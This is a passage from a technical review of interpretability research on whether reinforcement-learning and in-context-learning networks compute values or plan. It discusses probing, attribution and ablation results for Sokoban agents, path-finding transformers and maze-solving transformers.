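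Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied that action-value signals are real and spread across several brain areas, and that slow drift cannot fully explain them. Among more recent experiments, *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* describes a monkey neuron that fired more for a more valuable object, but only when the monkey was about to choose it, so its activity mixes value with choice. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, a mouse study, used intervention as well as correlation. It found that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons, but it still estimated the values from a fitted Q-learning model.

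The same problems can arise in a network that learns in context. Both its activity and the values in a successful run change gradually as the input gets longer. Demircan and colleagues compared their features with values learned from random rewards, which guards against some accidental matches. They did not follow Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's recommendation to compare the features with values from other runs.

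A linear probe could read values out of a network that never computes them. In the two-step task of the recurrent network, a latent-state learner keeps only the probability $b$ that S2 is the good state. The values of S2, S3 and action 1 are all linear in $b$ (action 1 has value $0.3+0.4b$), so a probe could read all three out perfectly from $b$ alone. Testing on new episodes would not reveal that the network computes no values, because the same relationship holds in all of them. Interventions might not reveal it either, since changing $b$ changes the choice in the same way as changing the values would.

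### Values do not settle the classification

Even a network that really computes values can be either kind of learner, because value iteration calculates them from a transition model. The grid values that Luo and colleagues decoded are route lengths on a known map, which is what a planner would calculate. Conversely, a learner can do without values whether or not it has a transition model:

| | With values | Without values |
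|---|---|---|
| No transition model | Q-learning | REINFORCE |
| Transition model | Value iteration | Searching a map for any route to the goal |

A failed search for values is even harder to interpret. The experimenter may have looked in the wrong place, such as the memory tokens of the TD network that Wang and colleagues constructed, or the network may encode values in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A more flexible probe could find those values, but it might instead compute them itself from other information in the network's activity.

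## Signs of planning inside a network

Both model-free and model-based learners can compute values, so researchers have also looked for planning itself. In a program such as MuZero, they can point to the learned model and the search that uses it. A trained network has no such labelled parts, so they need a definition of planning that doesn't require an explicit model.

### What counts as planning

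In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The agent can make these predictions in any way. The definition covers only decision-time planning, so it excludes background planners such as Dyna.

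The condition about consequences causes most of the difficulty. A Q-value also predicts something about the future, but only the total reward, not the states along the way. An agent that predicts those states must know something about transitions, even if that knowledge is spread over many weights.

Researchers look for four signs, and each can have another cause:

| Sign | Another possible cause |
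|---|---|
| The network represents future actions or intermediate states before the agent acts | A fixed habit, whose later steps are predictable from the present state |
| The represented route changes when it runs into an obstacle | Activity that settles slowly as information arrives from other parts of the input |
| More computing time improves performance without any new observations | Any computation that takes several rounds, including repeated TD updates |
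| Editing the represented route changes behaviour | A stored intention that the network never evaluated |

### Which memories affected the choice

In a transformer, an experimenter can also measure which memory tokens affected a choice. If the agent planned a route, the tokens that record the steps along it should be among them.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients for measurements of this kind. Let $f(x)$ be an output of the network, such as its score for going forward, and let $x'$ be a baseline input that carries no information, often all zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the output's sensitivity to each part of the input along the way:

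$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. This property, called completeness, is one of the axioms that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use to characterise the method in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

Suppose $x_1$ is 1 if the record shows an open passage from A to B, and $x_2$ is 1 if it shows one from B to C. Going forward is rewarded only if both passages are open, so $f=x_1x_2$. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sensitivity of $f$ to $x_1$ is $\alpha$, which averages ½ over the line. The same holds for $x_2$, so each record gets ½, and the two add up to 1.

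Suppose instead that $x_1$ and $x_2$ record the same passage and that either one is enough, so $f=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. The sensitivity to $x_1$ is then $1-\alpha$, which also averages ½. The attributions are the same as before, although the network needed both records in the earlier case and needs only one here. With ten records of the same passage, each would get an attribution of 0.1, so a step that the agent took often can look unimportant if the experimenter examines one token at a time.

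The baseline can hide a cause. If 0 stands for a closed passage and the baseline is all zeros, the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero, so the closed passage gets no attribution even if it is the reason for a detour. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) calls the choice of baseline an open research question. One of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues set for their method requires equal attributions for any two networks that give equal outputs for every input. Attributions to the input therefore cannot distinguish a planner from a latent-state learner if the two compute the same function.

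In attention ablation, the experimenter blocks one token from reading another and measures how much worse the output becomes. If the query token gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three memory tokens, blocking the first changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Losing one record lowers $f$ from 1 to 0 in the example with two passages, but leaves it at 1 in the example with two records of one passage. Ablation therefore distinguishes the two cases, but each duplicate record looks useless unless the experimenter blocks all the duplicates together.

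This test can also miss work that the network did earlier. After one walk down the corridor, the memory tokens record the steps from A to B, from B to C and from C to the goal, in that order. The last token can read the other two and store that going forward from A leads to the goal. If it does, a query about A needs only the last token, and blocking the query from reading the middle step changes nothing, even though the choice depended on that step. Detecting the dependence would require stopping the memory tokens from reading one another, or deleting the step from the input.

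Fang and Rajan (2025) applied both methods to maze-solving transformers in *From Memories to Maps*, assuming that a planner must retrieve the intermediate states of its route at decision time. Bush and colleagues relied on probes and edits. They avoided attribution methods because the results can depend on subjective interpretation.

### A Sokoban agent trained without a model

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. It cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues used 8 × 8 boards with four boxes and four targets. Their network has three recurrent layers and makes three passes, called ticks, through all of them before each move. Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board, so its activity has the same layout as the board.

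The network had no explicit world model and learned by an actor-critic method over 250 million steps. It gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing a box off one, gained 10 for finishing and lost 0.01 at every step. After training, it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. It also solved more of the difficult levels when the experimenters made it wait a few steps before its first move, an effect that had led earlier researchers to suspect that such agents plan.

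Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would take the form of a map, and looked for two quantities at every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never, and its correct value can be determined only from the agent's later moves.

They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers at the square in question, and larger ones read a 3 × 3 patch. For comparison, other probes read the same squares of the raw board. The agent never uses most squares again, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". The scores below prevent this by averaging the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over the five possible answers:

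| Quantity and size of probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction, 3 × 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction, 3 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square comparison is weak, because a single square of the raw board contains almost no information about the rest of the puzzle. But the larger patch helped the raw-board probes much more than it helped the probes on the network's activations, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square's position. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a schedule, such as the action it will take five steps later. Probes for these future actions did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even though they could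 read a whole layer.

Reading the map at successive ticks showed routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first represented a short route that pushed a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next ticks, the route changed to a longer one that worked. Routes also changed when the experimenters made walls appear or disappear during a level. These are selected examples from levels built to make the plans visible, so they do not show how often the network corrects itself.

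When the agent had to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks, the decoded maps predicted its later actions better. Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the network saved during training. They found that the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as the two map-like representations appeared.

To test whether the map guides behaviour, they built levels with a short and a long route. They then tried to make the agent take the long one by adding the probes' vectors to the network's activity. They added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, with rates for random vectors of similar length in brackets.

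| Edited layer | Agent's own route | Route of a box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. But the probes' vectors did better in every layer, which is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates these plans is weaker, because it came mostly from watching examples.

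### How the weights extend a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of the missing mechanism. They could read the plans of another network of the same design without probes. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. In 59 of the 96 channels, called plan channels here, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these channels carried over from earlier computation, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen plan channels.

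They then examined the weights that connect these channels. Suppose a box is four squares to the left of a target. The input first activates the "push right" channel at the box and next to the target. One set of weights copies this activity one square to the right, extending the route forward from the box, while another copies it one square to the left, extending the route backward from the target, until the two parts meet. Other weights let a route turn a corner. A wall produces negative activity, which the same weights carry back along the route, removing the route's last steps so that another route can take over. When two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

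The weights that shift activity by one square encode where each move leads, so they contain part of a transition model. Model-free training produced them, and the researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 helped the network keep longer routes stable, and it then solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the same activity also resembles Q-values. It becomes positive near targets and negative near obstacles, spreads along routes and determines which action the network takes. Unlike discounted values, however, it does not shrink with distance. The network usually takes the shorter route because activity spreading from the two ends of a short route meets sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one. One mechanism can therefore contain both a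 partial transition model and something like a set of values.

But this agent is not an in-context learner. The rules of Sokoban are the same in every level, so training could store them in the weights, and the whole board is visible from the start. The experiments show that a model-free outer loop can produce a planner, but not that a network can learn how an unfamiliar environment is connected from the record of its own experience and then plan with what it has learned.

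### Planning over a map learned in context

*Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) introduced tasks that require both. In the simpler one, an agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid of symbols. It sees only the symbol at its location and the symbol it must reach. Each time it reaches the goal it gets a new one, while the layout stays the same for the 100 steps of the episode. The next episode has new symbols, so the agent can't reuse what it learned about where the old ones were.

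Earlier memory-based agents explored well within each task but behaved as if they had forgotten the layout when the next goal appeared. Ritter and colleagues therefore built a network with a special planning module. Its memory stores each transition as the current observation, the previous action and the previous observation. The module adds the current goal to every memory and then lets all the memories exchange information repeatedly:

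$$B_{i+1}=f\big(B_i+\phi(B_i)\big),$$

where $B_i$ contains the vectors for all the memories after $i$ rounds, $\phi$ is attention among them and $f$ is a small feed-forward network. The weights are the same in every round. An actor-critic method trained the whole system on reward.

After a few goals in a new grid, the agent took the shortest possible paths. Finding such paths does not require a search. The grid always has the same shape, so a network could work out each symbol's coordinates from the record and head towards the goal, as in the Dark Room.

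The second task makes this shortcut less useful, because the connections change as well. Each episode takes place in a different neighbourhood from Google Street View, with five intersections and typically 12 locations. The agent sees a photograph of its current view and one of its goal, and it can turn left, turn right or move forward. The new agent reached 28.7 goals per 200-step episode in a part of Paris it had not seen in training. Agents with a memory but no planning module reached at most 14.5, and an agent with neither reached 10.0. After 10 to 15 goals, the new agent took no more steps than the shortest route required. Its performance dropped only slightly in neighbourhoods with seven or nine intersections.

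To see what the module computes, Ritter and colleagues froze its weights and replaced the part that chooses actions with a decoder. They gave the module every transition in an environment and trained the decoder to report the distance from a random location to a random goal. With more rounds of attention, the area where the decoder was accurate spread outward from the goal, and it kept growing when they used more rounds than in training. They conclude that the network had learned a procedure like value iteration.

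The decoder was nonlinear and could have done some of the computation. But every decoder had the same design, so the gain from additional rounds must have come from the module. The outward spread alone would also fit TD learning, since Wang and colleagues' construction moves values back one step per layer. The memories are better evidence for planning because they hold no rewards, so the network cannot find the value of a new goal by replaying past rewards. It has to infer from recorded transitions how other locations connect to that goal, so the record serves as a transition model. The network might do this by value iteration or by building a table of which locations lead to which, since both would produce the same spread.

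Unlike Bush and colleagues, who edited the decoded routes, Ritter and colleagues did not edit the decoded distances, so they did not test whether the agent uses them to choose actions. They also designed the module to support planning, so its success does not show that an ordinary transformer would learn to plan.

During its rounds of attention, the module uses the goal and the memories to compute something like a distance map. It receives the agent's present location only after these rounds are over, and a small network then looks up the best action for that location. This network does not step through the route. The module still plans at decision time, because it repeats the whole computation at every step with the current goal.

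### Joining stretches of a route in parallel

Transformers can learn something similar without a special module. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees. The input lists the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root. The network must output the path from the root to the goal, and it did so correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. Its training was supervised, without rewards or exploration, and the input describes the whole tree. But the tree is new each time and appears only in the input.

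The first layer gathers both ends of each connection into one token and copies the goal to the last token. Each later layer finds the connection that leads to the current node and moves one level up the tree. After six layers, the last token can contain a five-step route. To test this account, the researchers replaced a layer's attention output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed almost as well as before, as expected if that output encodes only the node.

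For longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once and stores the resulting stretches in tokens that have no other remaining use, such as commas. If the last token holds the stretch B–C–goal and a comma holds A–E–B, the network can join them into A–E–B–C–goal. Replacing the activity in these storage tokens had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away and very little at five, but a clear effect beyond that. In hard cases, the network also uses a rule of thumb that favours neighbouring nodes that are not dead ends. Bush and colleagues regard the task as much simpler than planning in their sense, and a tree does have only one path to the goal.

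A network can also overcome its limited depth by writing out intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that write the path from the goal back to the root and then reverse it. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, distinguish thinking within a policy's computation, as in the Sokoban agent, from thinking as an action that the policy selects. An in-context learner that outputs only its next move has to do all its planning within its computation.

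Within one pass, a network could also join stretches of equal length, the shortcut mentioned earlier for networks with few layers. Let $R_0(s,s')$ be 1 if state $s'$ is at most one step from $s$, and 0 otherwise. Repeating

$$R_{k+1}(s,s')=\max_u R_k(s,u)\,R_k(u,s')$$

doubles the reach in every round.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found this kind of doubling in trained language models, though in a task without goals or choices. The models read a series of instructions for rearranging three or five objects and had to give the final order. One mechanism combines neighbouring instructions into pairs, then pairs into fours, then fours into eights:

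$$h_{t,l}=a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t ,$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is what token $t$ contains after layer $l$ and each $a$ is one rearrangement. Probes recovered the right order for series whose length grew roughly exponentially with depth. When the researchers altered the first instruction and then restored the original activity in part of the network, the results fitted the same pattern. Some models used a second mechanism, which first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even and then combines the instructions in a similar way. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any model. They caution that their tests check necessary signs of each mechanism and do not prove that a model uses it.

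If a network joined routes in this way, its memory tokens could do most of the planning before the query token reads them. The query token would then need to read only a token that contains a stretch from the present state to the goal, or just the first action of that stretch. Blocking it from reading the steps in between would therefore not hurt performance.

Transformers that solve mazes do collect information in this way. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) describes attention in the first layer that gathers the maze's connections into semicolon tokens, apparently for later layers to use. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) used a linear probe to reconstruct an entire maze from the activity of a single token. A network with such a map could look up a whole route without reading the tokens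 that first recorded its steps, although the map itself is not yet a plan.

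## The maze transformers: tests for values and for planning

Fang and Rajan studied a transformer that has to reach a goal in an unfamiliar maze using only a record of earlier moves. Unlike Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding transformer, it did not receive a complete list of connections, and unlike Ritter and colleagues' street-view agent, it had no module designed for planning. Fang and Rajan looked inside it for the values that a model-free learner would store and the route that a planner would retrieve, and concluded that it was neither kind of learner.

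### Two families of mazes

Fang and Rajan trained the network, a three-layer causal transformer, by decision-pretraining. The memory tokens come first and the query token last, so the network processes the memory tokens without any information about where the agent is now.

One family of mazes consists of open 5 × 5 grids, where most pairs of squares have several equally short routes between them. The other consists of binary trees with seven levels and 127 states, where only one direct route connects any two states. The trees imitate a labyrinth for mice. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, found that mice there could make correct ten-bit choices, equivalent to picking one option out of 1,024, after only ten rewards. They estimated that this was about a thousand times the rate of learning in the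 usual experiments with two alternatives.

The network receives each state as a vector of numbers, called a code. The test mazes used codes that the network had not seen in training, so its weights could not store which codes are neighbours, and it had to work that out from the record. But the weights can store the general shape of the mazes, because every grid has five rows of five squares and every tree has seven levels. A few recorded transitions can then reveal a lot about the rest of the maze, as in Ritter and colleagues' grids of symbols.

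In a maze with one goal and predictable moves, the best action is a step along a shortest route, whatever the discount factor. Training therefore doesn't require the network to compute discounted values, and experimenters have no single correct discount factor to look for.

The proof by Lee and colleagues that decision-pretraining amounts to posterior sampling assumes an ideal network, and Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, found that trained networks depart from this ideal even on bandit problems. They define a posterior sampler by its action probabilities alone:

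$$\pi(a\mid D)=\int K(a\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

Here $D$ is the record, $\theta$ stands for the hidden properties of the task, and $K$ is a rule for choosing an action once $\theta$ is known. On a bandit, such an agent must ignore the order of the record, because the same pulls and rewards are equally good evidence in any order. Chen and colleagues replaced records with equivalent ones, $\sigma(D)$, and tested whether the change in each action's probability,

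$$X_a=\pi(a\mid D)-\pi(a\mid\sigma(D)),$$

averaged zero.

In a second test, a posterior sampler imagines further rounds using its own predictions, and its action probabilities after those rounds must on average equal its present ones. The original design does not predict rewards, so it cannot imagine rounds. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that can. All three designs consistently failed the test with equivalent records, and both variants also failed the test with imagined rounds. They failed even when they performed almost as well as Thompson sampling, the standard posterior sampler for bandits. Making the networks insensitive to order did not remove the failures.

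These tasks were bandits, not mazes, but the result is a reason to examine trained networks directly instead of inferring their algorithm from the training target. The order of the record could also matter in the maze transformers, because a later memory token can attend to an earlier one but not the reverse.

### Fast learning and shortcuts

Once the record contained a single reward, the network's return was close to the best possible. It also took shortcuts, routes shorter than those in its record, in more than 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent by chance. Simply repeating a successful path cannot explain these shortcuts.

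Fang and Rajan also trained Q-learners on the same records until the Q-learners' values stopped changing, and the transformer outperformed them. Such a Q-learner is a stronger baseline than the one in the corridor, which used each transition only once. If it stores its values in a table and moves are predictable, it learns the same values as a planner whose model consists of the recorded transitions. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, point out more generally that replaying past transitions is indistinguishable from using a perfect model, as long as the agent queries the model only about what it has observed. Vanseijen and Sutton (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, proved that replay is exactly equivalent to a model-based method for the narrower problem of policy evaluation.

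The comparison therefore already includes something close to a planner that knows only the recorded transitions. The transformer outperformed the Q-learners, which shows that it could use information from outside the record. The obvious source is the general shape of the mazes, which it could learn in training. Suppose an agent in a grid goes right from A to B, up to C and left to D. It has never gone up from A, so a table of recorded transitions has no entry for that move, and neither a Q-learner nor a planner restricted to the table can use it. An agent that has learned how grids work can infer that going up from A leads to D.

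A planner with the same general knowledge would also take this shortcut, because it would fill in the missing connections and then search for the shortest route to the goal. Fang and Rajan did not include such a planner. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, one of the main things a learned model can add to replay is the ability to generalise to transitions the agent has never made and to plan forward from its present state. In their experiment with a grid divided into four rooms, a Q-learner needed fewer steps when it also searched ahead with a learned model. Without a similar planning baseline for the maze transformers, their fast learning and shortcuts are evidence against ordinary Q-learning but not against planning.

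Another missing baseline is an agent that heads towards the goal. In an open grid, every move that reduces the straight-line distance to the goal also shortens the remaining route, so this agent always takes a shortest route without considering which squares are connected. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, faced this problem when they designed mazes for mice on a 6 × 6 grid of towers with removable walkways. With all the walkways in place, a mouse heading straight for the goal would always follow a shortest path.

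To separate the two strategies, Pereira and colleagues generated about 170,000 layouts and calculated how often the strategies required different moves. The layouts where the moves differed most often were mostly one long path folded into the grid, so the researchers also looked for layouts with more varied routes. In the chosen mazes, the mice mainly followed the shortest path. But mice that had spent ten days on the fully connected maze relied more on the straight-line direction in their first complex maze than mice without that experience did.

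Heading straight for the goal was never a mistake in the open grids, so the transformers trained on them did not need to learn anything more elaborate. The trees are a better test in this respect, because the agent has to choose the right branch and may have to move up before it can go down towards the goal.

### Looking for values

A network that chooses actions by their values should have those values available at the query token, where it makes the choice. Fang and Rajan therefore tried to decode the query state's value from that token's activity. In the grids, the error was about 0.04 at a discount of 0.8. With that discount, values range from 1 at the goal to 0.17 in the opposite corner, eight steps away, so the network seemed to represent value well.

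However, they could decode another quantity better. Let the goal be $\Delta x$ columns and $\Delta y$ rows away. Ordinary value depends on the number of steps, but it can be replaced by a version that depends on straight-line distance:

$$V_{\text{steps}}=\gamma^{|\Delta x|+|\Delta y|},\qquad V_{\text{line}}=\gamma^{\sqrt{\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2}} .$$

For example, a goal two squares across and two up is four steps away, but its straight-line distance is about 2.83. A goal four squares along the same row is at a distance of four by both measures.

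| Position of the goal | Value by steps | Value by straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Two across and two up | 0.8⁴ = 0.41 | 0.8^2.83 = 0.53 |
| Four along a row | 0.8⁴ = 0.41 | 0.8⁴ = 0.41 |

A learner that stores discounted reward should give both positions the same value, because the agent needs four moves from each. A network that represents straight-line closeness should give the diagonal position a higher value. The straight-line version decodes better, which suggests that the transformer represents where the goal is in space and does not store the expected reward from each square.

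The error of 0.04 is consistent with this, because the two quantities have a correlation of 0.97 over all pairs of different squares in a 5 × 5 grid. A linear probe with access only to the straight-line version could therefore predict ordinary value with a root-mean-square error of about 0.04. But this similarity also limits the evidence for the straight-line version, since the two never differ by more than 0.13. A grid with internal walls would separate them much more clearly, because neighbouring squares could then be many steps apart.

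In the trees, the decoders fitted value much less well at the same discount, accounting for at most about half of its variation ($r^2 \leq 0.53$). The fit was good at a discount of 0.4, but at that discount hardly any value remains beyond a step or two from the goal. The table shows this for a goal at the end of a branch.

| Steps from the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
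| Number of states | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 24 | 32 |
| Value at a discount of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Value at a discount of 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

Only three of the other 126 states are within two steps of the goal. Suppose a decoder gives the right value for these three and the same constant for the remaining 123. If every state is equally common in the test, this decoder reaches an $r^2$ of 0.95 at a discount of 0.4 and 0.45 at a discount of 0.8. If it also gives the right value for the two states three steps away, its $r^2$ at a discount of 0.8 rises to 0.59. The results in the trees are therefore roughly what one would expect if the query token contained a signal for being near the goal but no information about the values of states farther away.

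Such a signal would give the agent little guidance through most of the tree. At the top, six steps from the goal, the network has to choose between two branches. At a discount of 0.4, the first state on the correct branch has a value of 0.010 and the first state on the wrong branch has a value of 0.0016. A network could in principle act on such a small difference, but a good fit that depends almost entirely on the last two steps is no evidence that it does.

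These results are evidence against a learner that chooses by comparing discounted values at the query token, but not against model-free learners that don't need values, such as REINFORCE.

### Looking for a route

To test for planning, Fang and Rajan checked whether the network retrieves the states between the agent and the goal, which they assumed a planner must do at decision time. They first used integrated gradients to measure how much each memory token contributed to the decision. Tokens for states near the query state or near the goal had high attributions, while those for the states in between had low ones. This suggests that the network combines information about the agent's surroundings and the goal, but does not use the whole route to the goal.

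Low attributions could also be due to duplicate records, since an agent that wanders through a tree crosses its central states repeatedly. Attention ablation is a better test because it can block all the memories of a state together. When Fang and Rajan blocked the query token's attention to the memories of intermediate states, the network's decisions remained intact.

What this result rules out depends on which connections they blocked. They blocked only what the query token reads, one layer at a time.

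| Connection | During the ablation |
|---|---|
| From intermediate memory tokens to the query token, in the tested layer | Blocked |
| From intermediate memory tokens to the query token, in the other two layers | Open |
| From other memory tokens to the query token | Open |
| From earlier memory tokens to later ones, in all layers | Open |

The intermediate transitions also remained in the input. A network that read one step of the route in each layer should fail this test, because blocking a layer would remove a step. But a network that read the same information in two layers could pass with either one blocked. A network could also pass if the memory tokens had already combined the steps before the query token read them.

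The mechanism that Li and colleagues found in language models shows how little the final token may need to read. Fang and Rajan themselves cite this work for ways in which a transformer could plan a path. Suppose the input contains eight instructions for rearranging objects, numbered 0 to 7. In the first layer, token 7 reads token 6 and combines their two instructions. In the second, it reads token 5, which has already combined instructions 4 and 5. In the third, it reads token 3, which by then contains the combined effect of instructions 0 to 3:

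$$(a_0a_1a_2a_3)\,\big((a_4a_5)(a_6a_7)\big).$$

The last token now has the effect of all eight instructions, although it never attended directly to tokens 0, 1, 2 or 4. Blocking its attention to those four tokens would therefore not change the answer, but changing the first instruction would, because that instruction's effect travels through tokens 1 and 3. An ablation limited to the final token would miss such indirect effects. Li and colleagues could trace them because they restored the activity of whole groups of earlier tokens.

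Steps of a route are harder to combine than numbered instructions because consecutive steps can be far apart in the record, so the network first has to find which memories fit together. But a planner in these transformers would probably need some such way of combining steps. The route from the top of the tree to the end of a branch has six steps, and a route between distant ends has twelve, so a three-layer network that retrieved one step per layer could not cover either. Even Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer transformer could build only five steps of a route at its last token. The ablation therefore tests most directly for the kind of planning that a three-layer network is least able to perform.

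Many decisions in the trees also require no knowledge of the intermediate states. If the goal is at the end of a branch, the agent should move down from only the six states directly above the goal and up from the other 120. A network can choose to move up without finding the rest of the route if it can tell that the goal is not below the current state. When the network still makes such decisions correctly after the ablation, this shows that it did not need the intermediate memories, but gives little evidence about how it would solve a maze in which the first move depends on the whole route.

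The test shows that the query token does not need to retrieve the route in any single layer. Fang and Rajan then reconstructed algorithms in which the memory tokens prepare information that the query token later uses.

### State codes and depth

Two features of the original design could have shaped these results. Nearby states had similar codes, so the network could estimate how close the agent was to the goal by comparing two codes, without working out from the record how the states are connected. The network also had few layers, which restricts any computation that has to proceed step by step.

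Fang and Rajan repeated part of their analysis with uncorrelated state codes and with a six-layer network. With uncorrelated codes, the similarity of two codes no longer indicates distance, so the network has to learn from the record which states are neighbours. A six-layer network can retrieve twice as many steps one after another as the original three-layer network. In both cases, the attributions again showed little contribution from the states between the agent and the goal. So neither the similarity of the codes nor the limit of three layers can fully explain this pattern.

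These checks mostly used trees, and Fang and Rajan did not report value decoding or attention ablation for them. In the grids, if similarity between codes falls with straight-line distance, comparing the query state's code with the goal's would approximate $V_{\text{line}}$. The better decoding of straight-line value might then partly reflect how they generated the codes. Repeating the value test in grids with uncorrelated codes would show whether the network constructs a spatial map from the record. Repeating the ablation in the six-layer network would show whether the query token starts to rely on intermediate states in a deeper network, which attributions alone cannot establish.

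### The contrast with earlier claims of planning

Fang and Rajan contrast their findings with earlier reports of model-based behaviour in meta-trained networks. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) and Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) had found that recurrent networks made choices like a planner's in the two-step task. In the maze transformers, however, the internal evidence was not consistent with retrieving a route.

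The two sets of results are compatible. In the two-step task, a single transition leads from the first choice to the state that determines the reward, so a planner has no intermediate states to retrieve. The earlier evidence also came only from choices, which a latent-state strategy could have produced, as Wang and colleagues suspected of their own network. The recurrent networks learned from reward, whereas the maze transformers learned from labels that gave the best action. The maze experiments show that a network can find goals quickly without the query token reading a whole route, but they do not test whether the earlier networks used a transition model for their single step.

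## What the maze transformers compute instead

According to Fang and Rajan, a memory token records one transition and, by attending to earlier tokens, can also hold a result that depends on several transitions, such as where a state lies in the maze or whether it is on the way to the goal. These results form a flat map in the grids and mark a single route in the trees. Fang and Rajan proposed both algorithms as hypotheses and tested individual steps with probes and ablations.

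### How a map of a new maze forms

The network was trained only to produce correct actions, but its activity also came to reflect the layout of each maze. As the record grew, the similarities between the network's vectors for different states matched the true layout more closely. Matching places in different mazes also came to have similar vectors, although each maze used its own state codes.

Fang and Rajan point to a parallel in language models. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave models random walks over words arranged in a grid or ring that existed only in the prompt. The models' vectors for the words gradually took on the same arrangement. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, measured this effect as a correlation between two kinds of distance,

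$$D=\mathrm{Corr}\big(\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert_2,\;\lVert G_i-G_j\rVert_1\big),$$

where $h_i$ is the model's average vector for word $i$ and $G_i$ is the word's position in the grid.

A high correlation does not require much computation. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, started with random vectors $e_i$ for the 16 words of a grid and added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors:

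$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j .$$

After this single step, a two-dimensional plot of the vectors showed a clear grid. To see why, suppose rooms A, B and C in the corridor have codes of length 1 at right angles to one another, so every pair is 1.41 apart. After one round of mixing, A and B are 0.71 apart, as are B and C, while A and C are still 1.41 apart, so the three codes are evenly spaced on a line.

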